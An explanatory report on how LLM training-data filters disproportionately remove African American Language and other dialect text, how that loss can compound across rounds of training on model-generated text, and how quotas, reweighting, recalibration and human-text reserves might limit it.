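# Quotas, reweighting, filter recalibration and human-text reserves as defenses against repeated dialect filtering

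## How do training-data filters come to remove dialect text?

Developers train large language models on enormous collections of text, most of it from the public web. They usually start with Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that publishes regular snapshots of the web, and discard most of it, including spam, navigation menus, pornography, program code and pages in the wrong language. Programs do the sorting because there are too many pages for people to read.

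Dialect filtering occurs when a training-data filter removes text in a dialect at a higher rate than text in the standard variety of the same language, whether or not anyone intended it. Most measurements concern African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. Researchers compare it with White Mainstream English (WME), the variety common in newspapers and on Wikipedia.

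Filtering out dialect text matters more now that language models write part of the web. Developers collect text, filter it and train a model, and some of that model's output ends up in the next round's collection. A bias that looks tolerable in one round can therefore add up to a large loss over several. Possible defenses include setting a minimum quota for dialect text, giving the dialect text that survives extra weight in training, correcting the filter again each round, keeping a reserve of text known to come from people, and tagging pages by whether a person or a model wrote them. How well each defense works depends on how the loss arises.

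### From web crawl to training set

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a simple example of the process. Google researchers made it by filtering the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) later described what the filters kept and removed. The filters dropped lines without a closing punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages to which a language identifier gave less than a 0.99 probability of being in English. They also removed every page containing any word on a block list of obscenities. Of 1.1 billion pages identified as English, 395 million passed every filter except the block list, and 365 million of those passed the block list too.

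Later pipelines kept the rules and the language identifier and added trained classifiers. A toxicity classifier scores how offensive a text is. A quality classifier scores how closely a text resembles writing that the developers consider good. The developers then set a cutoff or sample pages according to their scores. Each of these tools can penalize dialect text in a different way.

### Block lists, language identifiers and toxicity classifiers

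A block list matches words and ignores context. The one used for C4 was first made to filter a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It contains a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use without hostility, and a single use is enough to remove an otherwise ordinary page of AAL. Dodge and colleagues sorted C4's documents by dialect, using an existing classifier trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. By this classification, the block list removed 42% of AAL documents and 32% of documents in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of WME documents. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% were largely sexual, and the rest included pages on medicine, science and law.

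Language identifiers are trained on examples of English, so unfamiliar spelling or grammar can lower a page's score even when every word is English. Filters drop pages that score below a cutoff, and a higher cutoff removes more of them. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists cutoffs from 0.50, in the data for Meta's first LLaMA model, to 0.99, in C4. The study ran ten filters over web pages whose creators had described themselves, and found that language identifiers can miss English from some parts of the world, partly because they treat each page as containing only one language. Outside English, the problem can begin with the language label, which may not distinguish dialects. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a filtered corpus of Somali web text, covers only Standard Somali. Its documentation notes that including the Maay Maay variety would require a language identifier that recognizes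 dialects.

Rules about word length, repetition and punctuation look more neutral, and in the one comparison by region they nearly are. Lucy and colleagues found that a widely copied set of such rules removed 26% of pages from Northern European sites and 31% from East Asian ones. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus, sets the thresholds for such rules separately for each language, using statistics from Wikipedia, the training texts of a language identifier and the crawl itself. This protects German from rules designed for English, but a dialect filed under its parent language still gets the parent's thresholds.

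Toxicity classifiers learn from example texts that annotators have labeled offensive or harmless. If annotators hear AAL as aggressive and label it offensive, the classifier learns to score it as toxic. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research on Perspective, a popular hate-speech detector, which found that the detector's scores aligned with the attitudes of conservative white female annotators, who tended to rate African American dialects as more toxic.

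### Quality classifiers

The same study mainly examines quality filtering. OpenAI had selected web text for GPT-3 with a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. OpenAI did not release the classifier, so Gururangan and colleagues built a replica from the published description. They used it to score articles from a collection of 910,000 published by newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. Articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. The individual effects were modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in the average score, and all the school and neighborhood variables together explained about 14% of the variation. Using "I" or "you" lowered an opinion piece's score by five points. News sites with poor records for accuracy scored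 no worse than reliable ones.

None of this work measured dialect directly, since the researchers knew where a school was but not how its students spoke. It does show how a filter can come to remove dialect text. The classifier is trained on two sets of text with no definition of quality, so it learns whatever separates them, including formality, topic and the habits of the people who wrote the approved set.

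Many developers have since replaced GPT-3's kind of filter with one based on a language model's ratings. They use the model to score a sample of pages, often for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, then train a much smaller classifier to predict those scores. The classifier needs little enough computation to run over the whole web. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus, was built this way. For *Gaperon* (2025), an English-French model suite, developers used a language model to rate the quality of 500,000 documents, trained a classifier on those ratings and kept the top 10% of their web text by score.

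Scoring pages for educational value separates content from style only imperfectly. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages passed the usual cutoff of 3 only after rewriting. Scores from two Nvidia classifiers shifted more. The rating model was partly at fault. On 100 documents chosen for large score changes, human raters using the same criteria gave scores that were 0.77 points lower on average. The experiment did not include a dialect, but if a more encyclopedic style raises a page's score when the facts stay the same, a page in AAL probably loses points for its style.

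### How much dialect text survives

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest measurements for AAL, covering 12 open English-language corpora. It used the same tweet-based dialect identifier as the C4 study and counted a document as AAL when that was the identifier's most likely label. The identifier makes errors, so every count is approximate. The study scanned eight corpora in full. For the four largest, it sampled up to 250 gigabytes per corpus, choosing data files by a pseudo-random ordering of their addresses, and reported 99% confidence intervals.

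| Corpus | AAL share of documents | A distinctive selection step |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% | Classifier for educational value |
| RedPajama | 0.007% | Classifier for resemblance to Wikipedia |
| OpenWebText | 0.01% | Links from popular Reddit posts |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% | Rules, without the educational classifier |
| C4 | 0.07% | Word block list |
| C4 without block list | 0.11% | Other C4 filters only |
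| Dolma | 0.12% | Toxicity classifier |
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% | Relatively little filtering |

Deas and colleagues compare these shares with the roughly 10% of Americans who speak AAL. The comparison needs care because people who speak AAL at home often write in something closer to WME, and web text is not a sample of conversation. Even in RedPajama-v2, which its makers left largely unfiltered so that others could experiment, AAL makes up only 0.18% of the text (±0.09 points). Most of the gap therefore arises before any quality filter runs.

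To isolate the filters' effect, the same researchers ran 16 of them on 235,490 AAL documents from RedPajama-v2 and an equal number in WME. They used only documents that the identifier had labeled with a probability of at least 0.8. Thirteen of the 16 filters, including language and toxicity filters, gave AAL the lower average score. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia alone as their example of good text.

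That result counts against the simple explanation that filters remove dialect text because it doesn't resemble Wikipedia. Filters that combined Wikipedia with books and Reddit-linked pages still scored AAL lower, so the other approved sources must matter. One possible explanation for the exceptions, which the study did not test, is that web pages labeled as AAL often list musicians and song titles, as Wikipedia does. A favorable score from one filter also doesn't determine how much AAL a whole pipeline keeps. RedPajama was filtered with one of the two exceptional classifiers, yet it has the second-lowest AAL share in the table.

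The test also compares average scores, not removal rates. The WME documents were about 50% longer than the AAL ones, and the replica of GPT-3's filter scored longer documents higher, so length may explain part of the gap. Genre also plays a part. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of AAL conversation above tweets and rap lyrics, but few such transcripts exist online.

Recent evidence on other dialects is thinner. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports counts of matched American and British forms in six training corpora. American forms were more common in all six, and their lead was larger in spelling than in vocabulary. The counts cover only what the corpora contain, so they cannot separate the effect of filters from the effect of how much American writing is on the web. British English also has its own standard form and plenty of edited prose, so it is a poor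 guide to how a stigmatized dialect fares.

### Relative retention

Removal rates are hard to compare across filters that differ in overall strictness. Relative retention, *r*, corrects for this by dividing the fraction of dialect text that a filter keeps by the fraction of standard text that it keeps. A filter with *r* = 1 has no dialect bias, however much text it removes.

C4's block list kept 58% of AAL documents and 93.8% of WME documents, which gives

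*r* = 0.58 / 0.938 ≈ 0.62.

Later counts by Deas and colleagues allow a rough check. They found 447,032 AAL documents in C4 without the block list and 280,604 with it, so 63% survived, compared with about 92% of all documents. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 0.68. Both studies used the same identifier, so their agreement is little evidence that the identifier is accurate.

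The loss is far more extreme in FineWeb-Edu, which its developers selected from FineWeb. The AAL share falls from 0.03% in FineWeb to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which implies an *r* of about 0.03. Some of that drop is surely due to genre, because an educational filter would discard song lyrics and social media posts in any variety of English. Some of it comes from the filter's strictness. Suppose that scores in both varieties follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the dialect's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. A lenient filter that keeps 90% of standard text then keeps about 84% of dialect text, so *r* is 0.93. A strict filter that keeps the top 10% of standard text keeps 5.7% of dialect text, so *r* is 0.57. The bias in the scores is the same in both cases, so average scores, such as those in the 16-filter test, cannot be converted into a loss without knowing the cutoff.

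A single *r* also averages over dialect features that the filter removes at different rates. In C4 without the block list, the AAL feature that an automatic tagger found most often was the absent copula, as in "he running". After the block list was applied, it was much rarer relative to the other features. The filter therefore leaves a smaller sample of AAL with a somewhat different mix of features.

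### Repeated loss and compounding loss

When a developer applies the same biased filter every year to a new crawl of human-written pages, the dialect's loss does not compound. Filtering multiplies the ratio of dialect to standard text by *r*, so a rare dialect that makes up a share *p*₀ of the unfiltered text has a share close to *r* × *p*₀ afterwards. If *p*₀ is 0.11%, as in C4 before the block list, and *r* is 0.62, about 0.07% is left. The next year's crawl starts again at 0.11%, and the filter again cuts the dialect's share by more than a third.

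If each new collection consists entirely of text written by the previous model, and that model uses the dialect exactly as often as its training text did, the second round begins at 0.07%. The filter is no harsher than before, but each round starts from what the previous one left, so after *n* rounds the ratio of dialect to standard text has been multiplied by *rⁿ*. The dialect's share falls to about 0.01% after five rounds and to 0.0009%, or roughly one document in 110,000, after ten.

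Both assumptions in that calculation could fail. Models may not write dialect as often as they read it. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) audited 39 combinations of model stage and framing, and found that each dialect feature it counted appeared in at most 2% of replies to requests in standard English. The study had excluded features that its counter flagged too often, which partly explains the low maximum, and 2% is too coarse to compare with shares of a tenth of a percent. Still, the result suggests that model output adds little dialect unless users write in it first.

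The value of *r* may also change between rounds. A model trained on text without the block-listed words will seldom write them, so a block list should have most of its effect in the first round. A classifier that marks text down for grammar and style can keep removing dialect in later rounds, because the AAL that passes one round still differs from WME in the next. If *r* rises because the surviving dialect has come to resemble the standard, the dialect's share of the text will look stable while the dialect loses its distinctive features.

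Web crawls mix human and machine text, and did so before chatbots. Google's patent site was the largest single source of text in C4, and Dodge and colleagues found that up to about a tenth of its patents had probably been machine-translated. With such a mixture, part of the dialect loss carries over into each new round and part is reset. How much carries over depends on how much of the new text people wrote.

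## What does it take to bound the total loss, and not only the loss in one round?

A developer who audits a filter can measure its relative retention, *r*, and require it to stay above some limit, such as 0.8. That rule caps a dialect's loss in any one round at 20%, but does not by itself cap the total loss, since losses can compound.

### A simple model of repeated filtering

The following model is only an illustration. It comes from no study, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose that people write a share *h* of each round's new text, the latest model writes the rest, and the developer discards all older text. The human text contains the dialect at its original share, *p*₀. The machine text contains it at *p*(*t*), its share in the model's own training data, provided that the model writes the dialect exactly as often as it read it. The filter then multiplies the dialect's share by *r*:

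*p*(*t*+1) = *r* [*h* · *p*₀ + (1 − *h*) · *p*(*t*)]

The formula is an approximation for small shares.

If *h* is above zero, the share stops falling at some point. The machine text brings in less dialect each round, but the human text keeps bringing in the same amount, and eventually this makes up for what the filter removes. Setting *p*(*t*+1) equal to *p*(*t*) gives the resting point:

*p*\* = *r* · *h* · *p*₀ / (1 − *r*(1 − *h*))

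With a filter of *r* = 0.8 and only model text in each round, the dialect falls to 11% of its original share after ten rounds and keeps declining toward zero. With 10% human text, the share settles at 29% of its original value, and with 50% it settles at 67%. Even with only human text, it settles at 80%. With 50% human text, the share is within about two percentage points of its final value after just three rounds.

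The resting point also gives a rule of thumb. The fraction of the original share that the dialect loses in the long run is

(1 − *r*) / (*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)),

which is never more than (1 − *r*)/*h*. The total loss is therefore at most the one-round loss divided by the human share. A one-round loss of 1% with 10% human text can grow to no more than 10%. A one-round loss of 20% with the same human text has a ceiling of 200%, which is no protection at all, and the actual loss is 71%. A useful bound needs a lower limit on *r* and a lower limit on *h*.

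The current value of *h* is uncertain. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that machines generated roughly 30% of the internet's content as of 2025. With *h* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.8, the dialect would settle at 74% of its original share, only six points below the level with no machine text, so most of the loss would still happen in a single round. But filters that favor fluent standard prose may keep machine text more often than human text. If they keep it twice as often, filtering would reduce a 70% human share to 54%.

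Compounding also adds little loss when a filter is very harsh, because the first round already removes most of the dialect's share. FineWeb-Edu's implied *r* of about 0.03 would leave 3% of that share after one round, and about 2% in the long run with *h* = 0.7.

The assumption that models write a dialect as often as they read it is probably too generous. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, compared texts with matching content in AAL and WME and found gaps at every stage of building and using a model. During training, a matched AAL–WME pair produced less similar updates to a model's parameters than two unrelated WME documents did. Yang measured how models process dialect in a single pass, so the study gives no figure for how much dialect they fail to reproduce. If a model wrote the dialect half as often as it read it, the resting point with *h* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8 would drop from 67% to 50%.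 Even an unbiased filter would then leave only 67%.

### Replacing old text or adding to it

Early research on model collapse often used the harshest case, called "replace", in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, object that this is unrealistic because older human text remains available as new machine text is added. Researchers call this second arrangement "accumulate". They point to theory and experiments in which a model's average error on real data grows without limit under replacement but stays bounded under accumulation.

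The objection is a good reason not to treat the 11% figure as a forecast. It is less reassuring about dialects, because common text dominates average error. Schaeffer and colleagues expect rare content to disappear, often to the harm of subgroups, but say it is unclear how much will disappear and how fast. They also knew of no work linking the way data accumulate to measures other than average error. Their realistic conditions include steadily improving quality filtering, which is reassuring for most text, but quality filters are one of the places where dialect loss begins.

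The simple model can cover accumulation too. Suppose the developer keeps the original human text and adds an equally large batch of filtered model text each round. Once the pool holds *t* batches, counting the original as the first, the next batch has a dialect share *r* times the pool's current one. Adding it multiplies the pool's share by

(*t* + *r*) / (*t* + 1).

With *r* = 0.8, the first factor is 0.90 and the tenth is 0.98, so each round removes a smaller fraction of the share than the one before. About 66% of the original share is left after ten rounds, 43% after a hundred and 27% after a thousand. The decline is slow, but it has no lower limit above zero. It roughly follows a power law. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves this kind of decay for variety in an accumulating pool under biased selection.

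Adding new human text restores the floor. If that text makes up a share *h* of every added batch, the pool settles at the same point as it would under replacement, and accumulation only makes it take longer to get there.

| Text used in each round (*r* = 0.8) | Dialect share after 10 rounds, relative to *p*₀ | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Model text only, old text discarded | 11% | Falls to zero |
| 10% new human text, old text discarded | 31% | 29% |
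| 50% new human text, old text discarded | 67% | 67% |
| Original text kept, model text added | 66% | Keeps falling slowly |
| Original text kept, batches with 10% new human text added | 68% | 29% |
| New human text only | 80% | 80% |

The accumulation figures are based on filtering each batch once. Running the same fixed filter over old text again removes nothing more, because text that passed once will pass again. But a developer who reprocesses the whole archive with a new filter each year could lose the protection of accumulation. If each new filter removed another 20% of the remaining dialect relative to standard text, the ratio of dialect to standard text would fall to 11% of its original level after ten rounds, the same as if the developer had discarded the original text.

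### A proven bound on amplified bias

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a bound with the same form as the rule of thumb. In their setup, each round adds *m* new examples labeled by people and *k* labeled by the current model to the existing data, and the next model trains on all of it. They measure a bias, such as how often an image tagger labels female doctors as nurses, and compare the model's value with the value in the original human data.

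Their bound depends on a condition called consistent calibration. When the learning procedure trains on a dataset, the bias in the model's outputs must on average stay within *δ* of the bias in that dataset. This has to hold for any set of labels the data might come to contain, since the labels change from round to round. If it does, the total amplification never exceeds

((*m* + *k*) / *m*) · *δ*,

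however many rounds follow. People supply a share *m*/(*m* + *k*) of the new examples, so the bound is the one-round error divided by the fresh human share. An error of one percentage point can grow to at most two if people label half the new examples, and to at most ten if they label a tenth.

An example from the paper shows why the condition matters. In a set of photographs of female healthcare workers that give no clue to their jobs, two-thirds are labeled "nurse" and one-third "doctor". A model that always picks the likeliest label calls every new one a nurse, while a model that samples labels in proportion to their frequency keeps the share of nurses at about two-thirds. In Taori and Hashimoto's language experiments, toxicity and repetition grew over the rounds, but much less when the model sampled its words than when it used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation.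 If a dialect made up a thousandth of the training data, a model that always chose the likeliest wording would write very little of it, even if the data had never been filtered.

The theorem does not include a filter, but one can treat filtering and training as a single procedure and let *δ* cover the loss from both. It also limits the absolute change in bias, which can be large relative to a rare dialect's share of text. For example, if the bias measure is that share and the share is 0.1%, an error of 0.1 percentage points with half the new text from people allows a change of 0.2 points. That is twice the dialect's entire share, so the error would have to be a small fraction of the share for the bound to be useful.

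The proof also assumes that the inputs stay fixed. That is plausible for photographs, since a tagging tool may not change what people photograph. With chatbots, the inputs are what users write, and users who get replies in standard English may stop writing to the model in dialect.

### How each defense changes the calculation

A minimum quota sets *p* directly. If too little dialect text passes the filter, the developer lets more through until its share reaches the required level, whatever *r* and *h* are. The bound therefore depends on how accurately the dialect identifier measures that share.

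Recalibration raises *r*. With 10% human text, raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts the resting point from 29% to 66%. With no human text, the same increase only slows the decline, leaving 60% after ten rounds instead of 11%. Reweighting can have a similar effect on the dialect's share. Counting each surviving dialect text 1.25 times in training cancels an *r* of 0.8, but it doesn't restore the lost texts.

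A reserve raises the human share. Increasing that share from 10% to 50% while *r* stays at 0.8 moves the resting point to 67%, about as much as the improved filter does. If all the human text also skipped the filter, the resting point would be 83%. A cap on machine text also raises the human share. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, suggests limiting synthetic content to about 20% in large dialect-data pipelines. In the simple model, that would put the resting point at 76%.

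Provenance tags don't change any of these quantities by themselves, but they let a developer know the human share. If a developer believes that half of the new text is human but only a tenth is, they will expect the dialect to settle at 67%, when it will settle at 29%.

### Losing rare words by chance

An unbiased filter keeps the dialect's expected share constant in the simple model, but particular words can still disappear by chance. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated how quickly this happens. Their simplest language model is trained by counting how often each word occurs. It then generates a new corpus of the same size by drawing words at those frequencies, and the next model trains only on that corpus. If a word is not drawn, its count is zero and no later model can produce it. A word that occurred once has about a 37%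 chance of disappearing in the first round.

Suresh and colleagues proved that a word with *λ* occurrences in the original corpus survives *k* rounds with probability at least

1 − exp(−*λ*/*k*).

A word that occurred ten times has at least a 63% chance of surviving ten rounds. For a hundred rounds, the guarantee drops to about 10%. A word that occurred a hundred times is almost certain to survive ten rounds. Because the guarantee depends on the number of occurrences, a larger corpus protects rare words even if the dialect's share of it stays the same.

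A biased filter weakens this protection. With *r* = 0.8 and only model text, a word that began with 100 occurrences is expected to have about 11 after ten rounds, and chance is then much more likely to eliminate it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives a related result for a broader family of models. Under its assumptions, preventing collapse requires the amount of training data to grow each round, faster than linearly when estimation is unbiased and even faster when it is substantially biased.

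Schaeffer and colleagues use a similar word-drawing model to argue that total collapse, where only one word is left, is remote. The expected number of rounds before it happens grows with the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. They conclude that with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing. But a regional expression with a dozen written examples can disappear in the first few rounds, long before total collapse, though new human text gives it a chance to return.

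A dialect's share can therefore hold steady while parts of the dialect disappear. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) found the same problem with images in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. They trained generators on small pictures of clothing for six rounds. In each round they mixed a fixed number of fresh real examples with the previous model's output, and they deliberately perturbed some of that output. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The perturbation had scattered the typical bags while pushing other items across the classifier's boundary for bags.

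Something similar may happen in language. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) argues that when a model trains on its own text, surface markers become more common while deeper syntax dies out. The proposed reason is that a construction requiring several choices in sequence loses probability at each one. A dialect might then keep its recognizable spellings but lose much of its grammar, and a dialect identifier that relies on the spellings would not detect the loss.

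### Why overall metrics can miss the damage

Developers usually judge a training run by metrics that average over all text, such as perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. If AAL makes up 0.07% of a test set, as it does of C4's documents, doubling the prediction loss on AAL raises the average loss by less than a tenth of a percent.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether harm to a group can appear before the overall metrics react. They studied gender and occupation, not dialect, and used no filter. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then trained it for five more rounds, each on biographies written by the previous round's model. In the "recursive" version, each round continued from the latest model, and in the "iterative"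 version, each round restarted from an earlier one. To generate a biography, the model either continued the first 30 tokens of a real one ("seeded") or wrote a new one after seeing three human-written examples ("few-shot").

Their main measure was the gap between men and women in how often the model chose the correct profession from two options. They squared the gap for each profession and averaged the results. They also gave the model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge where guessing scores about 25%. After training on the human biographies, the gap score was 13.18, perplexity was 16.07 and the MMLU score was 42.14.

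| Version | Gap after round 1 | Gap after round 5 | Perplexity after round 5 | MMLU after round 1 | MMLU after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, seeded | 15.84 | 19.38 | 10.55 | 41.97 | 32.08 |
| Recursive, few-shot | 16.36 | 13.45 | 11.30 | 40.55 | 24.63 |
| Iterative, seeded | 17.51 | 17.92 | 15.64 | 42.16 | 39.14 |
| Iterative, few-shot | 16.39 | 18.90 | 14.32 | 41.49 | 37.31 |

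The clearest example is the first round of the iterative seeded version, where the gap score rose by a third while perplexity and MMLU barely changed. In the recursive seeded version, the gap kept growing for most of the run as perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55.

Part of the improvement in perplexity probably means only that the machine-written biographies had become easier to predict, because Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training data. MMLU scores also fell, especially in the recursive versions, but the damage appeared later there than in the gap score. In the recursive few-shot version, the gap peaked at 18.82 in the second round and then fell almost to where it began. By then MMLU was at the level of guessing and the model was choosing the right profession less often, so the smaller gap is hardly a recovery. The scores also fluctuate between rounds, and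 training on the human biographies alone had already raised the gap from 10.32.

The practical lesson for dialect filtering is to measure each dialect separately, on a fixed set of human-written text kept out of training. Perplexity on the latest training mix can improve because the mix has lost its less predictable text.

### The state of direct evidence

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs a dialect-biased filter over several rounds and compares defenses against it. Work on dialects and recursive training together is mostly argument. Zaghouani's self-described conceptual paper discusses "prestige drift", in which standard forms replace a dialect's own too slowly to notice in any one exchange. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) warns that variants missing from today's training data may be lost permanently as models retrain on machine text. Jarvis and colleagues add that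 tools for detecting and removing synthetic text may discard authentic but uncommon language, including reclaimed words.

These arguments are plausible and start from well-documented biases, but the size of the total loss is not well documented. Estimating it for a real dialect would require the filter's *r* in each round, the human share of what passes, and the rate at which models reproduce the dialect in their training data. Researchers have rough values of *r* for a few corpora, a contested estimate of the human share, and almost no data on the reproduction rate.

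An experiment comparing defenses would also need more than the five or six rounds that Proskurina and Zhang used. After five rounds with *r* = 0.8, a pool that keeps its original text and adds only model output still has 74% of its original dialect share, while a mixture with 50% new human text has 67%. The pool would therefore rank first in a five-round test, even though its share never stops falling.

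## Do minimum quotas keep a dialect in the training data?

A minimum quota, or retention floor, requires a set amount of each dialect's text to survive filtering in every round, however biased the filter is. With a floor of 0.1%, text labeled as dialect still makes up at least 0.1% of the training data in the fiftieth round.

The weak point of a minimum quota is the labeling, because a program has to decide which texts count toward it. When native speakers checked one such program, fewer than half of the texts they judged in every range of the program's scores had identifiable features of African American Language (AAL).

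### How a quota works

A simple version has five steps:

1. Run a dialect identifier over the collected text and label each document.
2. Set a floor for each dialect, as a number of documents.
3. Score every document with the usual quality filter and rank the documents within each dialect, so that AAL documents compete only with one another.
4. Take the highest-ranked documents in each dialect until its floor is full.
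5. Fill the rest of the corpus with the highest-scoring documents left over, whatever their dialect.

Suppose a developer collects a million documents, 2,000 of them in a dialect, and wants to keep about 100,000. If the dialect's average quality score is 0.3 standard deviations below the standard variety's, as in the earlier bell-curve example, an ordinary filter keeps about 114 dialect documents. A floor of 0.2%, the dialect's share of the collection, requires 200. To meet it, the developer adds the next 86 dialect documents by score and drops 86 standard documents that scored just above the cutoff, which changes less than 0.1% of the corpus.

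A minimum quota can only keep documents that earlier filters haven't removed. If a language identifier or a word block list has already discarded much of the dialect, the developer must apply the quota to the collection from before those steps.

Step 3 also leaves some of the bias in place. If the filter scores nonstandard grammar lower, the quota fills with the dialect documents that contain the least nonstandard grammar. A developer could instead remove obvious spam and choose dialect documents at random from the rest, although this would lower average quality.

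### Choosing the floor

The floor could be based on the number of people who speak the dialect or the dialect's share of unfiltered text, or it could be a fixed count of documents. For scale, C4 has 365 million documents, and Deas and colleagues found 447,032 labeled AAL in the version without the block list.

| Basis for the floor | Documents needed in a corpus of C4's size | Average copies of each labeled document |
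|---|---|---|
| Share of Americans who speak AAL (10%) | 36.5 million | 82 |
| A round figure of 1% | 3.65 million | 8 |
| A fixed count (0.27% of this corpus) | 1 million | 2.2 |
| Share of text before the block list (0.11%) | 410,000 | 1 |

A floor based on a dialect's number of speakers seems fair, but people write a dialect less than they speak it. The size of the floor also depends on which population the developer counts, since AAL speakers are a tenth of Americans but a much smaller fraction of English users.

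A larger crawl would ease the shortage of text. AAL makes up 0.18% of RedPajama-v2's 20.8 billion documents, or about 37 million, which is just enough for a 10% floor in a corpus the size of C4. To meet that floor, the developer would have to accept nearly every document labeled AAL, regardless of quality, while keeping fewer than 2% of the others.

More generally, the largest floor a developer can set without copying documents is the dialect's share of the collection divided by the fraction of the collection the developer keeps. AAL makes up 0.03% of FineWeb, and FineWeb-Edu has about 3.7% as many documents as FineWeb, so FineWeb-Edu's floor for AAL could be at most about 0.8% without copying.

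A more modest floor is the dialect's share of unfiltered text. This means keeping dialect and standard text at the same rate (*r* = 1), without having to decide how much dialect a corpus should contain. But it does not correct any gap that already exists on the web, which accounts for most of the gap for AAL.

The effect of a quota also depends on when the developer measures the dialect's unfiltered share. A floor fixed at the original share stays constant, but one that the developer updates each round falls with the dialect's share, because each new collection includes model output. In the earlier example, where models write a dialect half as often as they read it, the dialect's share fell to 67% of the original even with an unbiased filter, and an updated floor would fall with it.

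A fixed minimum number of documents suits rare words, because their survival depends on how many times they occur, not on their share of the corpus. If a regional expression appears once in every 10,000 dialect documents, a minimum of a million dialect documents would contain about 100 occurrences, enough to make its survival over ten rounds almost certain in the word-drawing model of Suresh and colleagues. However, the dialect's share shrinks as the corpus grows. A developer could set both a minimum count and a minimum share and use whichever requires more text.

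### Quotas over several generations of models

The closest multi-round test of quotas used images. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of models in which each generation learned from the one before. In one setup, each classifier trained on labels its predecessor had assigned. In the other, each image generator also trained on its predecessor's images and supplied the images for a new classifier.

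For each training batch, Wyllie and colleagues' quota method, STAR, draws a pool of samples 25% larger than the batch, or 33% larger for one dataset, and uses classifiers to label each image by group and class. It then fills an equal quota for every combination of group and class as far as the pool allows, and completes the batch with random images from the rest of the pool. Wyllie and colleagues chose equal quotas for convenience and said that no distribution is a neutral standard for the best mix of groups.

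All four datasets consist of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits and SVHN contains house numbers. The researchers tinted these images red or green to create two artificial groups. CelebA and FairFace contain photographs of faces. The table compares chains with and without STAR. "Fairness gaps" are differences between groups in how often a classifier gives the favorable answer or makes an error.

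| Dataset and groups | Generations | Quotas for classifiers, in the chain of classifiers | Quotas for generators, in the chain of generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, red or green | 40 | Smaller gaps at first, but the error gap grew after generation 15 | Better balance and smaller gaps, lower accuracy |
| SVHN, red or green | 40 | Smaller gaps, lower accuracy | Better balance, but classifiers still favored one group |
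| CelebA, gender | 5–10 | Smaller gaps | Better balance, still not equal |
| FairFace, race and age | 5–10 | No improvement in fairness | Little or no improvement |

Men made up about 42% of the original photographs in CelebA. Without quotas, their share of the generated images eventually fell to zero. Quotas for the generator kept the groups closer to balance, but not equal.

A dialect quota depends on how accurately its identifier labels text, just as the racial quotas for FairFace depended on a classifier. That classifier was right about 80% of the time for white faces and only about 45% of the time for the others. The generators also produced too few images of some groups to fill their quotas. Scarcity in the original data did not cause these problems, because FairFace's racial groups were nearly equal in size.

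Wyllie and colleagues also warn that quotas may speed up the damage they are meant to prevent. The method selects samples from scarce groups more often, and models relabel those samples more often too. Errors can then build up faster, and the group's data may pass through more generations of copying. The researchers consider this mechanism likely but did not measure it separately. It would apply to a dialect quota if model output could count toward the quota. Drawing new human text each round would avoid the repeated copying.

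Quotas made less difference when half of a classifier's training data was real, because the real data had already prevented much of the harm. This fits the simple model of dialect loss, in which a minimum quota helps most when the share of human data is low.

The experiments also suggest checking a quota against the original data. In one chain of MNIST classifiers, the error gap averaged less than 0.06 when the researchers compared each classifier with its predecessor, but it grew to more than 0.2 when they used the original data as the baseline. A developer who compared each year's corpus only with the previous year's could miss a similar drift.

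STAR is still only loosely comparable to a dialect quota. No biased filter removed images between rounds, and the smaller group was never rare at the start. The method would also fail for a rare dialect unless its pool were changed. With a batch of 256, the pool holds 320 samples, and only about 27% of such pools would contain any text from a dialect with a 0.1% share. A dialect quota therefore has to be filled by searching the whole collection.

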